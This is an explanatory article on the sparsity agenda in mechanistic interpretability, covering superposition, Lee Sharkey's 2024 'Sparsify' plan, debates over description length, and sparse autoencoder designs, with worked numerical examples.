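# The Sparsity Agenda in Mechanistic Interpretability: Its Argument, Milestones, Risks and Use for Alignment

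## What sparsity means in interpretability, and the 2024 research plan

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers work roughly as they would to reverse-engineer a program without its source code. They try to find the network's parts, learn what each one does, and check their explanation against how the network behaves. The sparsity agenda is one answer to what these parts are. On this view, a network can be broken down into a very large number of parts, only a few of which matter for any given input.

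A list of numbers is sparse when most of its entries are zero. In interpretability, the word usually describes activity. A model may represent many things, but a sentence about French cooking activates only a handful of them and leaves the rest at zero. The word can also describe wiring. In a sparse network, each neuron connects to few others. Something sparse in either sense can still be large. For example, a dictionary of a hundred thousand entries is sparse if a typical input uses twenty of them.

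The agenda takes its name from "Sparsify", a research plan that interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey published in April 2024. Following the plan requires some vocabulary and one geometric idea.

### Weights, activations and neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention block carries information from one token's position to another's, and a second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both blocks add their results to each position's vector, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts that vector into a score for every token that might come next.

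The weights, or parameters, are the entries of the matrices by which the layers multiply their inputs. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every text. The activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text, so they vary with the input. A neuron is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP. It takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

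Anyone who holds a copy of the model can read off all of these numbers exactly. The trouble is knowing what they stand for.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to a single thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the same classifier that fires for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher learns very little from seeing that such a neuron is active. Monosemantic neurons would be far more useful,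 but they seem to be rare in language models.

One explanation for this starts with the idea of a feature, which is a property of the input or the computation that the model represents, such as "this text is French". Elhage and colleagues suppose that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The classic evidence comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. If they are right, an activation vector is the sum of the directions of its active features, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. Each neuron corresponds to an axis of this space, but features need not lie along the axes.

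A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model gains from representing more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and each neuron helps represent many features. This arrangement, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, is called superposition. The overlap makes one active feature look like the faint presence of others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Whether the extra features are worth the interference depends on sparsity.

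### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case fits on a sheet of paper. A layer has two dimensions, and the model needs three features, A, B and C. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

*a* = (1, 0), *b* = (−1/2, √3/2), *c* = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The model stores the features that are present by adding up their directions. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. A ReLU then sets negative readouts to zero.

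| Active features | Stored vector | Readouts for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A is active alone, the two false readings are both negative and the ReLU removes them, so the third feature causes no error. When A and B are active together, each lowers the other's reading, and both come out at half their true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the result is the same as for an input with none of them present.

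Whether superposition helps depends on how often features are on together. Suppose each feature is fully on with probability *p*, independently of the others, and otherwise off. Exactly two are on with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which gives a squared error of 0.5, and all three are on with probability *p*³, which gives an error of 3. The triangle's expected error is therefore 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. The alternative without superposition is to give A and B a dimension each, drop C, and always guess C's average value, which has an expected error of *p*(1 − *p*). The two schemes have equal error at *p* = 1/3, and superposition does better only when features are sparser than that. If each feature is on half the time, the triangle's error is more than twice that of the alternative (0.56 against 0.25). If each is on one time in twenty, it is about a twelfth (0.004 against 0.048).

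Elhage and colleagues found that networks can learn such arrangements in training without being designed to. They trained very small networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions (for instance, 20 features into 5) and then reconstruct them, and varied how often the features were active. When the features were often active, the network stored only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions, then in triangles, pentagons and other regular figures. A version of the network without the ReLU never stored extra features, however sparse they were, because it could not discard the interference between them.

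Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions rather than two. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a great many features could fit with only slight overlap between any two. A small negative bias before the ReLU can remove the slight positive interference this overlap causes. Elhage and colleagues therefore hypothesized that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, highly sparse networks, but they said it was very unclear how much of their toy results would carry over.

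### From toy models to language models

If superposition does occur in language models, sparsity also suggests a way to undo it. Recovering thousands of feature strengths from a few hundred activations is normally impossible because there are more unknowns than equations, but it becomes possible if nearly all the unknowns are zero. Mathematicians had studied this problem for years as compressed sensing, and neuroscientists had worked on sparse dictionary learning, a closely related problem in which the feature directions are also unknown. Interpretability researchers settled on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a large dictionary.

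Three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), then at the AI company Conjecture, published the first trial of SAEs in response to it, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from 512 known directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and trained an SAE to reconstruct them. The SAE could have reconstructed the activations well using other directions. To the researchers' slight surprise, the dictionary it learned closely matched the known directions, even when the dictionary was several times larger than necessary.

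The results were much less clear on activations from a small language model. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features, which should not happen if they are all converging on the same underlying set. Sharkey and colleagues offered "very weak, tentative evidence" that a model with a residual stream 256 numbers wide might hold over 100,000 features, and warned that extracting that many could cost more than training the model. Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure because readers had made too much of it. He also suspected that the team had not trained the SAEs on the language model for long enough.

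Two groups took the method further in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied SAEs to two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Sharkey supervised the project. The researchers asked a language model to describe each latent in words, then scored the description by how well it predicted when the latent would fire. By that measure, the latents were easier to interpret than single neurons, random directions, or the directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the SAE scored about the same as independent component analysis, and in the last layer it brought almost no improvement. Cunningham and colleagues thought the scoring method might be part of the reason, because it ignored features'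 effects on the output, which are often the best explanation of features late in a network.

The other group, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first tried to design models without superposition. They even trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. Superposition therefore cannot be the only cause of polysemanticity, which matters for later attempts to work with neurons directly. The group then turned to SAEs. Using 8 billion activation samples from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, they trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features and closely studied one with 4,096. They argued that its typical feature was interpretable and that the features together explained a good part of what the layer did.

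Both papers studied models far smaller than frontier models, and a one-layer network lacks most of what makes large models hard to understand, especially how features in one layer build on those in another. Still, by the end of 2023 researchers had a single, fairly simple method that needed little compute and appeared to extract interpretable parts from real language models.

### The "Sparsify" plan

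Sharkey published "Sparsify: A mechanistic interpretability research agenda" on 3 April 2024, while he was at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation he had co-founded. Its central goal was "satisfactory whole-network mechanistic interpretability". Earlier work had mostly taken one behaviour, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift, and traced the parts of the network responsible for it. Sharkey wanted to map the entire network first, in units that the network itself uses, and then use that map to explain particular behaviours. The plan had five objectives.

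1. **Improved SAEs** (from the start, until one year): dictionaries that capture more of what a network does with fewer latents and less computing power, including inside attention blocks, where existing SAEs gave an incomplete account.
2. **Decompiled networks** (from month 2, until a year and a half): a version of the model whose whole computation, from input to output, runs on sparse latents instead of the original neurons.
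3. **Abstraction above raw decompilations** (from month 3, until two years): a grouping of those latents into circuits, sets of connected parts that together carry out one function, and into higher-level units where the raw description is still too long.
4. **Deep description** (from month 6, with no end date): automatic explanations in words of what each part does, which draw on the parts before and after it as well as on the text that sets it off.
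5. **Applications** (from month 6, with no end date): safety tests that examine a model's internals, comparisons of alignment methods, targeted changes to a model, predictions of what it could do, and possibly training that uses the internal evidence.

The order of the plan's stages matters more than their overlapping dates suggest, because deep description starts from a decompiled network. Sharkey wrote that a network could not be fully decompiled without a satisfactory way to break up attention blocks. Some applications need only partial knowledge. In discussion of the plan, he suggested that auditing a model for deception might require explaining only a tiny fraction of it. Training a model against its own interpretability tools might require an almost complete explanation.

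He described the time windows as high-variance estimates of what a community of researchers, rather than a single team, might achieve. Counted from publication, the first three windows ended in April 2025, October 2025 and April 2026.

Sharkey has since moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company. He is a Principal Investigator there, according to the profile *Lee Sharkey* from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. Several of his team's methods break up a model's weights instead of its activations.

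## The argument that sparse parts are the right unit of analysis

Anyone who wants to take a network apart has many kinds of part to choose from, including single weights, neurons, whole layers, and directions in a layer's activation space. Sharkey (2024), in *Sparsify*, argued for the latents that SAEs learn. Spelled out, his argument has four premises:

1. A good explanation of a network is both accurate and short.
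2. A network represents a great many features but uses only a few of them on any one input.
3. A list of active latents therefore describes the network's activity briefly and without much loss.
4. Each latent is also easy to describe in words.

Critics who replied to the post asked whether sparse latents meet the standard of accuracy and brevity, and what a description of a network has to cover. They mostly did not dispute the standard itself.

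### Accuracy and length

Sharkey divided mechanistic interpretability into three steps. In the first, mathematical description, researchers break the network into parts that do not yet have labels. In the second, semantic description, they work out in words what each part does. In the third, validation, they check whether those descriptions predict the network's behaviour. For example, if they describe a part as "the gender of a noun", removing it should leave the model unable to choose between *le* and *la* in French. If the model still chooses correctly, the researchers need a better description or different parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a later review of the field by 29 researchers, kept the three steps but called the first one decomposition.

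The researchers also need a way to tell a good description from a bad one. Reading out every weight in the network would be perfectly accurate and would satisfy nobody, because the list is enormous and none of its entries has a meaning in words. A shorter description nearly always leaves something out. Sharkey therefore judged descriptions by accuracy and length together, and did so separately for the mathematics and the words:

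| | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical description | How closely the parts reproduce the network's behaviour | How many mathematical objects there are |
| Semantic description | How well the words predict what the network does | How many words or concepts the account needs |

On this view, a new method is an improvement if its descriptions are more accurate at the same length, or shorter at the same accuracy. The four criteria do not specify how much extra length a gain in accuracy justifies, so they do not determine which description is better when one is twice as long as the other and slightly more accurate. Sharkey answered, in the comments under the post, that the accuracy a researcher needs depends on what the description is for.

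### Neurons, SVD directions and polytopes

Sharkey thought several earlier choices of unit had failed by this standard. Neurons are easy to list, but a polysemantic neuron needs a long label to cover everything it responds to. A researcher who wants to know how the model handles Korean must look at many neurons, each of which also has unrelated functions.

Other researchers had tried directions from older statistical methods. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) expresses activations as sums of a few patterns with no negative entries. Sharkey acknowledged that these directions arguably shorten the mathematical description, but they too are polysemantic, so the description in words stays long. SVD cannot avoid polysemantic directions in a layer with superposition,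 because the layer has more features than perpendicular directions.

Polytopes have the opposite problem. Each ReLU in a network is either on or off for a given input. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the network is a linear function, which is easy to describe exactly. The patterns divide the input space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. But *n* ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is more than a quadrillion for 50 ReLUs. Sharkey accepted that polytopes may capture the network's nonlinear structure more accurately than directions do, but rejected them because the description is far too long.

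He also mentioned attribution maps, which highlight the pixels or words that seem to have influenced an output. The maps are short and easy to read, but researchers had often found them misleading, so they fail on semantic accuracy.

### Why SAEs seemed to fit

Training an SAE penalises error in reconstructing the activations and activity among the latents. Sharkey took the reconstruction penalty to favour accurate mathematical descriptions and the sparsity penalty to favour short ones. To support the claim that latents also have short descriptions in words, he relied on the finding by Cunningham, Bricken and their colleagues that latents seemed more monosemantic than the alternatives.

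Nothing in the training corresponds to semantic accuracy, because the training uses no labels, and only validation can show whether a label is right. The training objective also matches mathematical accuracy less closely than it appears to, because rebuilding a layer's activations is different from preserving what the network does with them. A small error in a direction that later layers rely on may do more damage than a large error elsewhere. Sharkey made this point in the plan, which proposed also training SAEs on their effects in later layers. One commenter doubted that reconstruction error measured "what the network does" at all, since SAEs in toy experiments can find the true directions while reconstructing imperfectly.

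Sharkey also preferred SAEs because their latents combine. If texts vary in language (ten possibilities), topic (a hundred) and tone (five), a method that sorts activations into clusters needs 5,000 clusters to cover every combination. A dictionary with one latent for each language, topic and tone needs only 115 latents, and describes each text with three of them. Clustering is sparser, because each activation belongs to exactly one cluster, but the dictionary gives researchers parts that they can describe once and recognize in new combinations.

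In *StefanHex's Shortform*, a researcher compared clustering with SAEs on activations from Pythia-70M. Like SAE latents, the clusters seemed monosemantic on a quick look at the texts that activated them most. The check was informal, and the researcher warned that the SAEs may have been weak. Still, if clusters also look monosemantic, then looking monosemantic is not much evidence that SAEs have found the network's reusable parts.

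### Whether the model itself is sparse

It is reasonable to expect a language model to have sparse features. In the toy models, superposition helped only when features were rarely active together, so a network that represents many features in few dimensions probably has sparse ones. Ordinary text also suggests sparsity, since most topics are absent from most sentences.

The latents cannot settle the matter, though, because their sparsity is partly a product of training, which pushes an SAE towards sparse latents whatever the activations are like. One critic of SAEs made the related point that a latent may reflect the data rather than the network's computation. If an image model keeps enough information to work out whether a photograph contains a bush, an SAE may learn a latent that tracks bushes. This shows that bushes occasionally appear in photographs, but not that the network computes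 with a variable for "bush". Another commenter thought that SAEs make more sense for language models and other generative models of messy data, presumably because a model has to keep track of what a text is about in order to continue it. The expectation is reasonable, but this reasoning does not prove it.

### Counting the bits

A sparse description of an activation can take fewer bits than a list of all its numbers. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, each activation is a vector of 768 numbers, so listing them at 8 bits each takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits.

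Now suppose that sender and receiver both hold a dictionary of 16,384 latents, and that 32 of them are active on this input. The sender has to state which 32, and how strongly each is active. The number of ways to choose 32 latents out of 16,384 is the binomial coefficient C(16384, 32), so naming the right set takes

log₂ C(16384, 32) ≈ 330 bits.

The strengths, at 8 bits each, take another 256. The total is 586 bits, less than a tenth of the original.

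The receiver also needs the dictionary, which has 16,384 directions with 768 numbers each, or about 100.7 million bits. Each activation saves 6,144 − 586 = 5,558 bits, so the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 18,000 activations. That is very few by the standards of this research, where Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion.

The dictionary's cost also explains why maximum sparsity is a bad goal. Consider a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation in the dataset. Only one latent is ever active, which is as sparse as a description can get. The table compares the three schemes on a million activations, in millions of bits:

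| Scheme | Active latents | Dictionary | Activations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | none | 0 | 6,144 | 6,144 |
| SAE with 16,384 latents | 32 | 101 | 586 | 687 |
| One entry per activation | 1 | 6,144 | 20 | 6,164 |

The last scheme has simply moved the raw data into the dictionary and added an index.

All of this ignores reconstruction error, which matters a great deal. Suppose the SAE accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the receiver needs the original numbers at full precision. The sender must then transmit the leftover error too. If that error resembles Gaussian noise spread evenly over the 768 dimensions, each leftover number takes about ½ log₂ 10 ≈ 1.7 bits fewer than the original number did, or about 1,276 bits fewer in total. The exact description takes 6,144 − 1,276 + 586 = 5,454 bits, only 11 per cent fewer than the raw activation. If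 the SAE accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, the exact description is still only about a third shorter.

Most of the tenfold compression therefore comes from discarding detail. This loses nothing important if the detail is noise that later layers don't use, but if they do use it, the description is short because it omits part of the computation.

### The size of a complete explanation

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented under Sharkey's post that there were good reasons to expect that a full explanation of a network's behaviour could not be much smaller than the network. A 10-terabyte model might need an explanation of about 10 terabytes, roughly ten million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Human concepts might make it a hundred times shorter, which would still leave a hundred thousand books. Alternatively, researchers might never write out the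 full explanation, and instead generate the relevant part when someone asks a question.

Sharkey found the estimate reasonable but replied that AI systems could do most of the reading and writing, and that many uses need only a small part of the manual. He put the part needed for a deception audit at 0.0001 per cent of the model, which on Greenblatt's numbers would be 10 megabytes out of 10 terabytes, or about ten books. An auditor would still have to find the relevant part, and Sharkey's preference for mapping the whole network first suggests that finding it may take far more work than explaining it.

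Greenblatt agreed that handing the work to AI systems was plausible and probably necessary. He wanted supporters of the plan to acknowledge that a sparse description with a "short description length" could still be very large in absolute terms.

His other doubts were about evidence. He thought it unclear whether SAEs worked well at their stated purpose, and unclear, though probably at least partly true, that superposition and polysemanticity were good ways of thinking about networks. He offered a bet against the claim that mild changes to SAEs would let researchers write short, understandable explanations that recover more than 75 per cent of the training compute of a model's components. To measure this, researchers replace a component with their explanation of it and see how much worse the model predicts text. They then estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that performs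 as badly as the original would if its whole network were treated the same way. The explanation passes if that figure is more than 75 per cent of the compute used to train the original.

This is a much harder test than reconstructing activations, because the predictions have to come from the explanation in words. Greenblatt said he would also be interested in a practical task showing that the basic method worked well enough.

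Sharkey asked whether the problem was the goal or the method. Greenblatt saw no clear reason why such explanations should be impossible, but several reasons why they should be very hard. He gave ambitious bottom-up interpretability, which starts from a network's small parts and builds upwards, around a 5 per cent chance of full success before AI massively speeds up the research, and maybe 10 per cent before AI makes human researchers obsolete. By success he meant knowing how to do all of the interpretability work once powerful AI systems were available to carry it out, even if nobody had yet done it. These were rough estimates from 2024, and he gave no calculation for them. He still considered the research a decent bet and thought it might produce smaller benefits along the way.

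### The network and its data

Another commenter, Erik Jenner, questioned whether SAEs shorten anything. Fewer latents are active on each input, but there are more of them in total, and replacing activations with reconstructions makes the model worse at predicting text. The extra latents can add many parameters. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, and an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 25 million, counting both its encoder and decoder. One SAE for each of the model's 12 layers comes to about 300 million parameters, more than twice as many as the model itself.

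Jenner pointed out that anyone who tolerates a large drop in performance could get a shorter description by training a smaller model. He also doubted that counting active latents captured anything useful, because with enough latents only one needs to be active at a time, "but clearly that's not helpful".

Sharkey conceded that SAEs are longer than neurons as a description of the network alone. He argued that an explanation should cover what the network does across a dataset, because a network with superposition carries out different computations depending on which features are present. A record of that activity is far larger than the weights, so a dictionary can shorten the total description by more than its own length, as it does in the table of bits. A new text that combines features and circuits researchers have already described adds only a short list to the total. If the dictionary had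 one latent per input, each new text would need a new entry, and the description would grow as fast as the data.

A third participant objected that the dataset is larger than the network only by a constant factor. A common rule is to train language models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Sharkey replied that the relevant size is closer to the product of the number of tokens and the number of weights than to their sum, because each token interacts with the weights. A model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens would have up to 2 × 10¹⁹ such interactions.

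Sharkey's reply deals well with the case of one latent per input, but it answers the comparison with a smaller model less well. He assumed a smaller model that performs just as well as the original, which would presumably have to do more of its computing in superposition and so would be no easier to describe. But Jenner meant a smaller model that performs worse. A better answer may be that a smaller model is a different network, so describing it does not explain how the original works.

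Jenner accepted that the network and its data together might be the right thing to describe, but he thought nobody had defined the terms. Anyone describing a network by its active parts must specify what can count as a part, when a part is active, and how to compress the resulting lists. Different choices can reverse the conclusion about which description is shorter. If any computer program can serve as a description, the shortest is probably unlike either a neural network or an SAE. Jenner's best attempt at a fair rule was to write the computation as a circuit of additions and multiplications and count the connections. He could not tell whether SAEs improved even on the original network by that measure. Sharkey said he would also like a more formal account, but did not feel well placed to supply it. Someone else proposed treating an explanation as a formal proof about the network's behaviour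 on a dataset. The length of such a proof is easy to measure.

### From short codes to short explanations

Even a precise way of counting mathematical objects would not explain why the objects should be easy to describe in words. Sharkey admitted in the plan that he had no formal justification for this. His case rested on sparsity appearing to work and on "a vague assumption" that the data contain sparse features. He invited others to examine the assumption and hoped they might find something better than sparsity to optimise.

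One commenter offered part of a justification. The work of explaining an activation grows in proportion to the number of active features if later layers respond to each feature separately, but it can grow exponentially if they respond to combinations, because *k* active features form 2ᵏ combinations. Ten features form 1,024, and thirty-two form more than four billion. On this reasoning, the penalty for activity should rise steeply as more latents become active. The commenter suggested multiplying (1 + strength) across all latents, which gives 2ᵏ when *k* latents have strength 1 and the rest have strength 0. This penalty did slightly better than two others in a single toy experiment.

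*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) took up the question through information theory. It treats an SAE as a way to compress activations into explanations that one person could send to another, and judges the explanations by the minimum description length principle. The principle favours the dictionary for which

bits for the dictionary + bits for the activations, given the dictionary

is smallest, provided that the explanations are equally accurate. Sparsity then becomes a special case of a more general preference for concise explanations, a version of Occam's razor.

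The two goals can conflict. Suppose the earlier dictionary of 16,384 latents, with 32 active, is doubled in size. If 31 active latents now suffice, the description is sparser, but each latent takes more bits to identify, and the total rises from 586 bits to about 600. If 30 suffice, the total falls slightly, to 582 bits, but that saving must still offset the 100.7 million bits needed for the extra dictionary entries. A researcher who cares only about sparsity would enlarge the dictionary in both cases.

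The same accounting gives another answer to Jenner's case of a single active latent, where every possible text has its own dictionary entry. In discussing the work, one of the researchers put the typical description from an SAE at 1,405 bits. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so picking out one text of 128 tokens takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 1,999 bits, not counting the impossibly large dictionary itself. The researcher called the calculation illustrative. It assumes that all latents are equally common, and giving common latents shorter codes would make the SAE's description even shorter.

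Description length is a better-motivated target than sparsity, and it rules out the silliest solutions. But it doesn't complete the argument, because it measures how many bits it takes to send a description, not how hard the description is to understand. A compressed file, for example, is shorter than the original document but much harder to read. Whether latents that compress activations well also have short, accurate labels is still an empirical question. In their 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues still listed as an open problem that the field's decomposition methods "lack solid theoretical foundations".

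Experiments with sparse weights support the link between sparsity and understanding. In a November 2025 paper, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with most of their weights fixed at zero. They found that greater sparsity made circuits easier to understand but made the models less capable.

Sharkey himself soon had reason to doubt that SAE latents were the right unit. He co-wrote the 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (listed in ML Anthology's *Sharkey, Lee*). He did not give up on description length, however. That June, the podcast host Daniel Filan interviewed him in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* about a paper with "Minimizing Mechanistic Description Length" in its title, in which the parts counted were pieces of the network's weights.

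## Learning sparse features from a model's activations

Sharkey's first objective was to improve SAEs within a year. In April 2024, most researchers still used much the same SAE as Bricken and colleagues had. Its loss function made latents activate too weakly, many latents never activated, and researchers had no standard way to judge an SAE's quality. Researchers have since largely fixed the weak activations and found ways to greatly reduce the number of latents that never activate. They have made less progress on judging SAE quality and on attention.

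### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a longer list of latent strengths, *z*. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*_pre) + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_pre

Each row of *W*_enc is the pattern that one latent responds to, and each column of *W*_dec is the direction that latent contributes. The vector *b*_enc gives each latent its own bias, while *b*_pre is an offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder puts back. Training adjusts all four to minimise

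‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latents' strengths, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. A more direct penalty would be the number of active latents, called L0. But that number stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

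Researchers also usually keep every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without reducing the number of active features.

A tiny SAE shows what happens in one training step. Suppose the language model produces the activation *x* = (3, 1), and the SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, every latent has a bias of −0.5, *b*_pre stays at zero, and λ is 0.2.

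1. **Encode.** The dot products are 3, 1 and −1. Adding the bias gives 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5, and the ReLU turns the last of these into 0.
2. **Decode.** The two active latents rebuild the activation as (2.5, 0.5).
3. **Compute the loss.** The squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The penalty is 0.2 × (2.5 + 0.5) = 0.6, so the loss is 1.1.
4. **Find the gradients.** Strengthening either active latent reduces the error at a rate of 1 and raises the penalty at a rate of 0.2, so both should get stronger. The inactive latent gets no gradient, because the ReLU is flat below zero.
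5. **Update.** With a learning rate of 0.01, the encoder and decoder shift slightly, and the trainer rescales the directions to length 1. The same activation now produces strengths of about 2.59 and 0.59, and the loss falls to 0.92.

Real training averages the gradients over a large batch of activations and repeats the step many thousands of times. The language model's own weights never change.

### Why the L1 penalty weakens latents

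Suppose an activation contains one feature, with a true strength of 1, and one latent already points in exactly the right direction. With λ = 0.2, the loss at strength *z* is

(1 − *z*)² + 0.2*z*.

Its derivative is −2(1 − *z*) + 0.2, which is zero at *z* = 0.9. The SAE has the right feature but gives it an activation 10 per cent too low, because raising *z* from 0.9 to 1 would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error. This is called shrinkage, or feature suppression.

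For a feature of true strength *g*, the best value is *g* − λ/2, so every feature loses the same amount, here 0.1. A feature of strength 5 loses only 2% of its strength, one of strength 0.2 loses half, and one of strength 0.1 or less disappears. A smaller λ would shrink features less but leave more latents active.

One fix leaves the trained SAE unchanged and multiplies each latent by a correction factor. Another changes the penalty so that it rises more slowly as a latent gets stronger. With a square root in place of L1, the example becomes (1 − *z*)² + 0.2√*z*, and the best strength is about 0.95. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) reports that experiments with such penalties had mixed success.

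### Separating presence from strength

The more successful designs determine whether a feature is present separately from how strong it is. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, introduced the gated SAE, in which a gate switches each latent on or off and another set of values gives its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pulls the strengths down.

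A TopK encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied this older idea to language models at OpenAI. At equal sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs and about as well as gated SAEs, and its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size.

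They also measured how much of that lead came from shrinkage. They froze the dictionary and the choice of active latents, then searched for the activation strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs the strengths rose on average, as the theory predicts, but in TopK SAEs they did not. The correction closed only part of the gap, so TopK must also have learned better directions or chosen better latents.

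TopK gives every token exactly *k* latents, although some tokens surely need more than others. BatchTopK instead keeps an average of *k* latents per token across a batch. If *k* is 2 and a batch has two tokens with latent values of (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), it keeps the four largest values overall, three from the first token and one from the second. After training, it keeps the latents above a fixed threshold instead, so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

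JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.9 stays 0.9. The jump has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate gradient near the threshold.

| Design | Latents that stay active | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | All with a positive value | λ |
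| Gated | Those whose gate is open | λ |
| TopK | The *k* largest for each token | *k* |
| BatchTopK | The largest in the batch, *k* per token on average | *k* |
| JumpReLU | Those above their own threshold | λ, starting thresholds, width of the gradient approximation |

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, instead organise the dictionary into nested sets of latents. For example, training might reconstruct each activation from the first 1,000 latents, from the first 4,000 and from all 16,000, and minimise the sum of the three errors. The early latents have to be useful without the later ones, which encourages them to stay general while the later ones fill in detail. This matters because ordinary SAEs often split a general feature into narrower ones as the dictionary grows.

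### Latents that never fire

In the worked example, the inactive latent received no gradient. If that happens on every input, the latent can never recover, and researchers call it dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents died when they took no precautions. They also cite an SAE from Anthropic with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-dimensional example of how training can get stuck with a dead latent. The example has two latents and two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur together. The first latent fires for both features and always outputs (0.5, 0.5), while the second never fires. The first latent is therefore wrong by (0.5, −0.5) on one feature and by (−0.5, 0.5) on the other. These errors cancel in the gradient,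 so training stops, even though giving each feature its own latent would remove the error.

Bricken and colleagues had restarted dead latents on activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues instead began training with the encoder and decoder directions aligned, and added a small loss that trained dead latents to predict the remaining error. In their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, only 7 per cent were dead.

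### Training on what the rest of the model does

All these designs still reward an SAE for rebuilding one layer's activations, whether or not later layers use the information. Braun and colleagues, in a project that Sharkey originated, trained SAEs on their effect instead. They put the SAE's output in place of the original activation, let the rest of the language model run, and compared its predictions with the original ones. The loss for this end-to-end SAE is

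KL(*ŷ*, *y*) + φ‖*z*‖₁,

where *y* and *ŷ* are the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the replacement. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and φ plays the same role as λ.

A model might reach the same predictions through unusual computations in its later layers, so Braun and colleagues also trained a version of the SAE with an added penalty for changing the activations in those layers. They compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, chosen because they worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts. Without an SAE, the model's prediction loss was 3.139.

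| SAE | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

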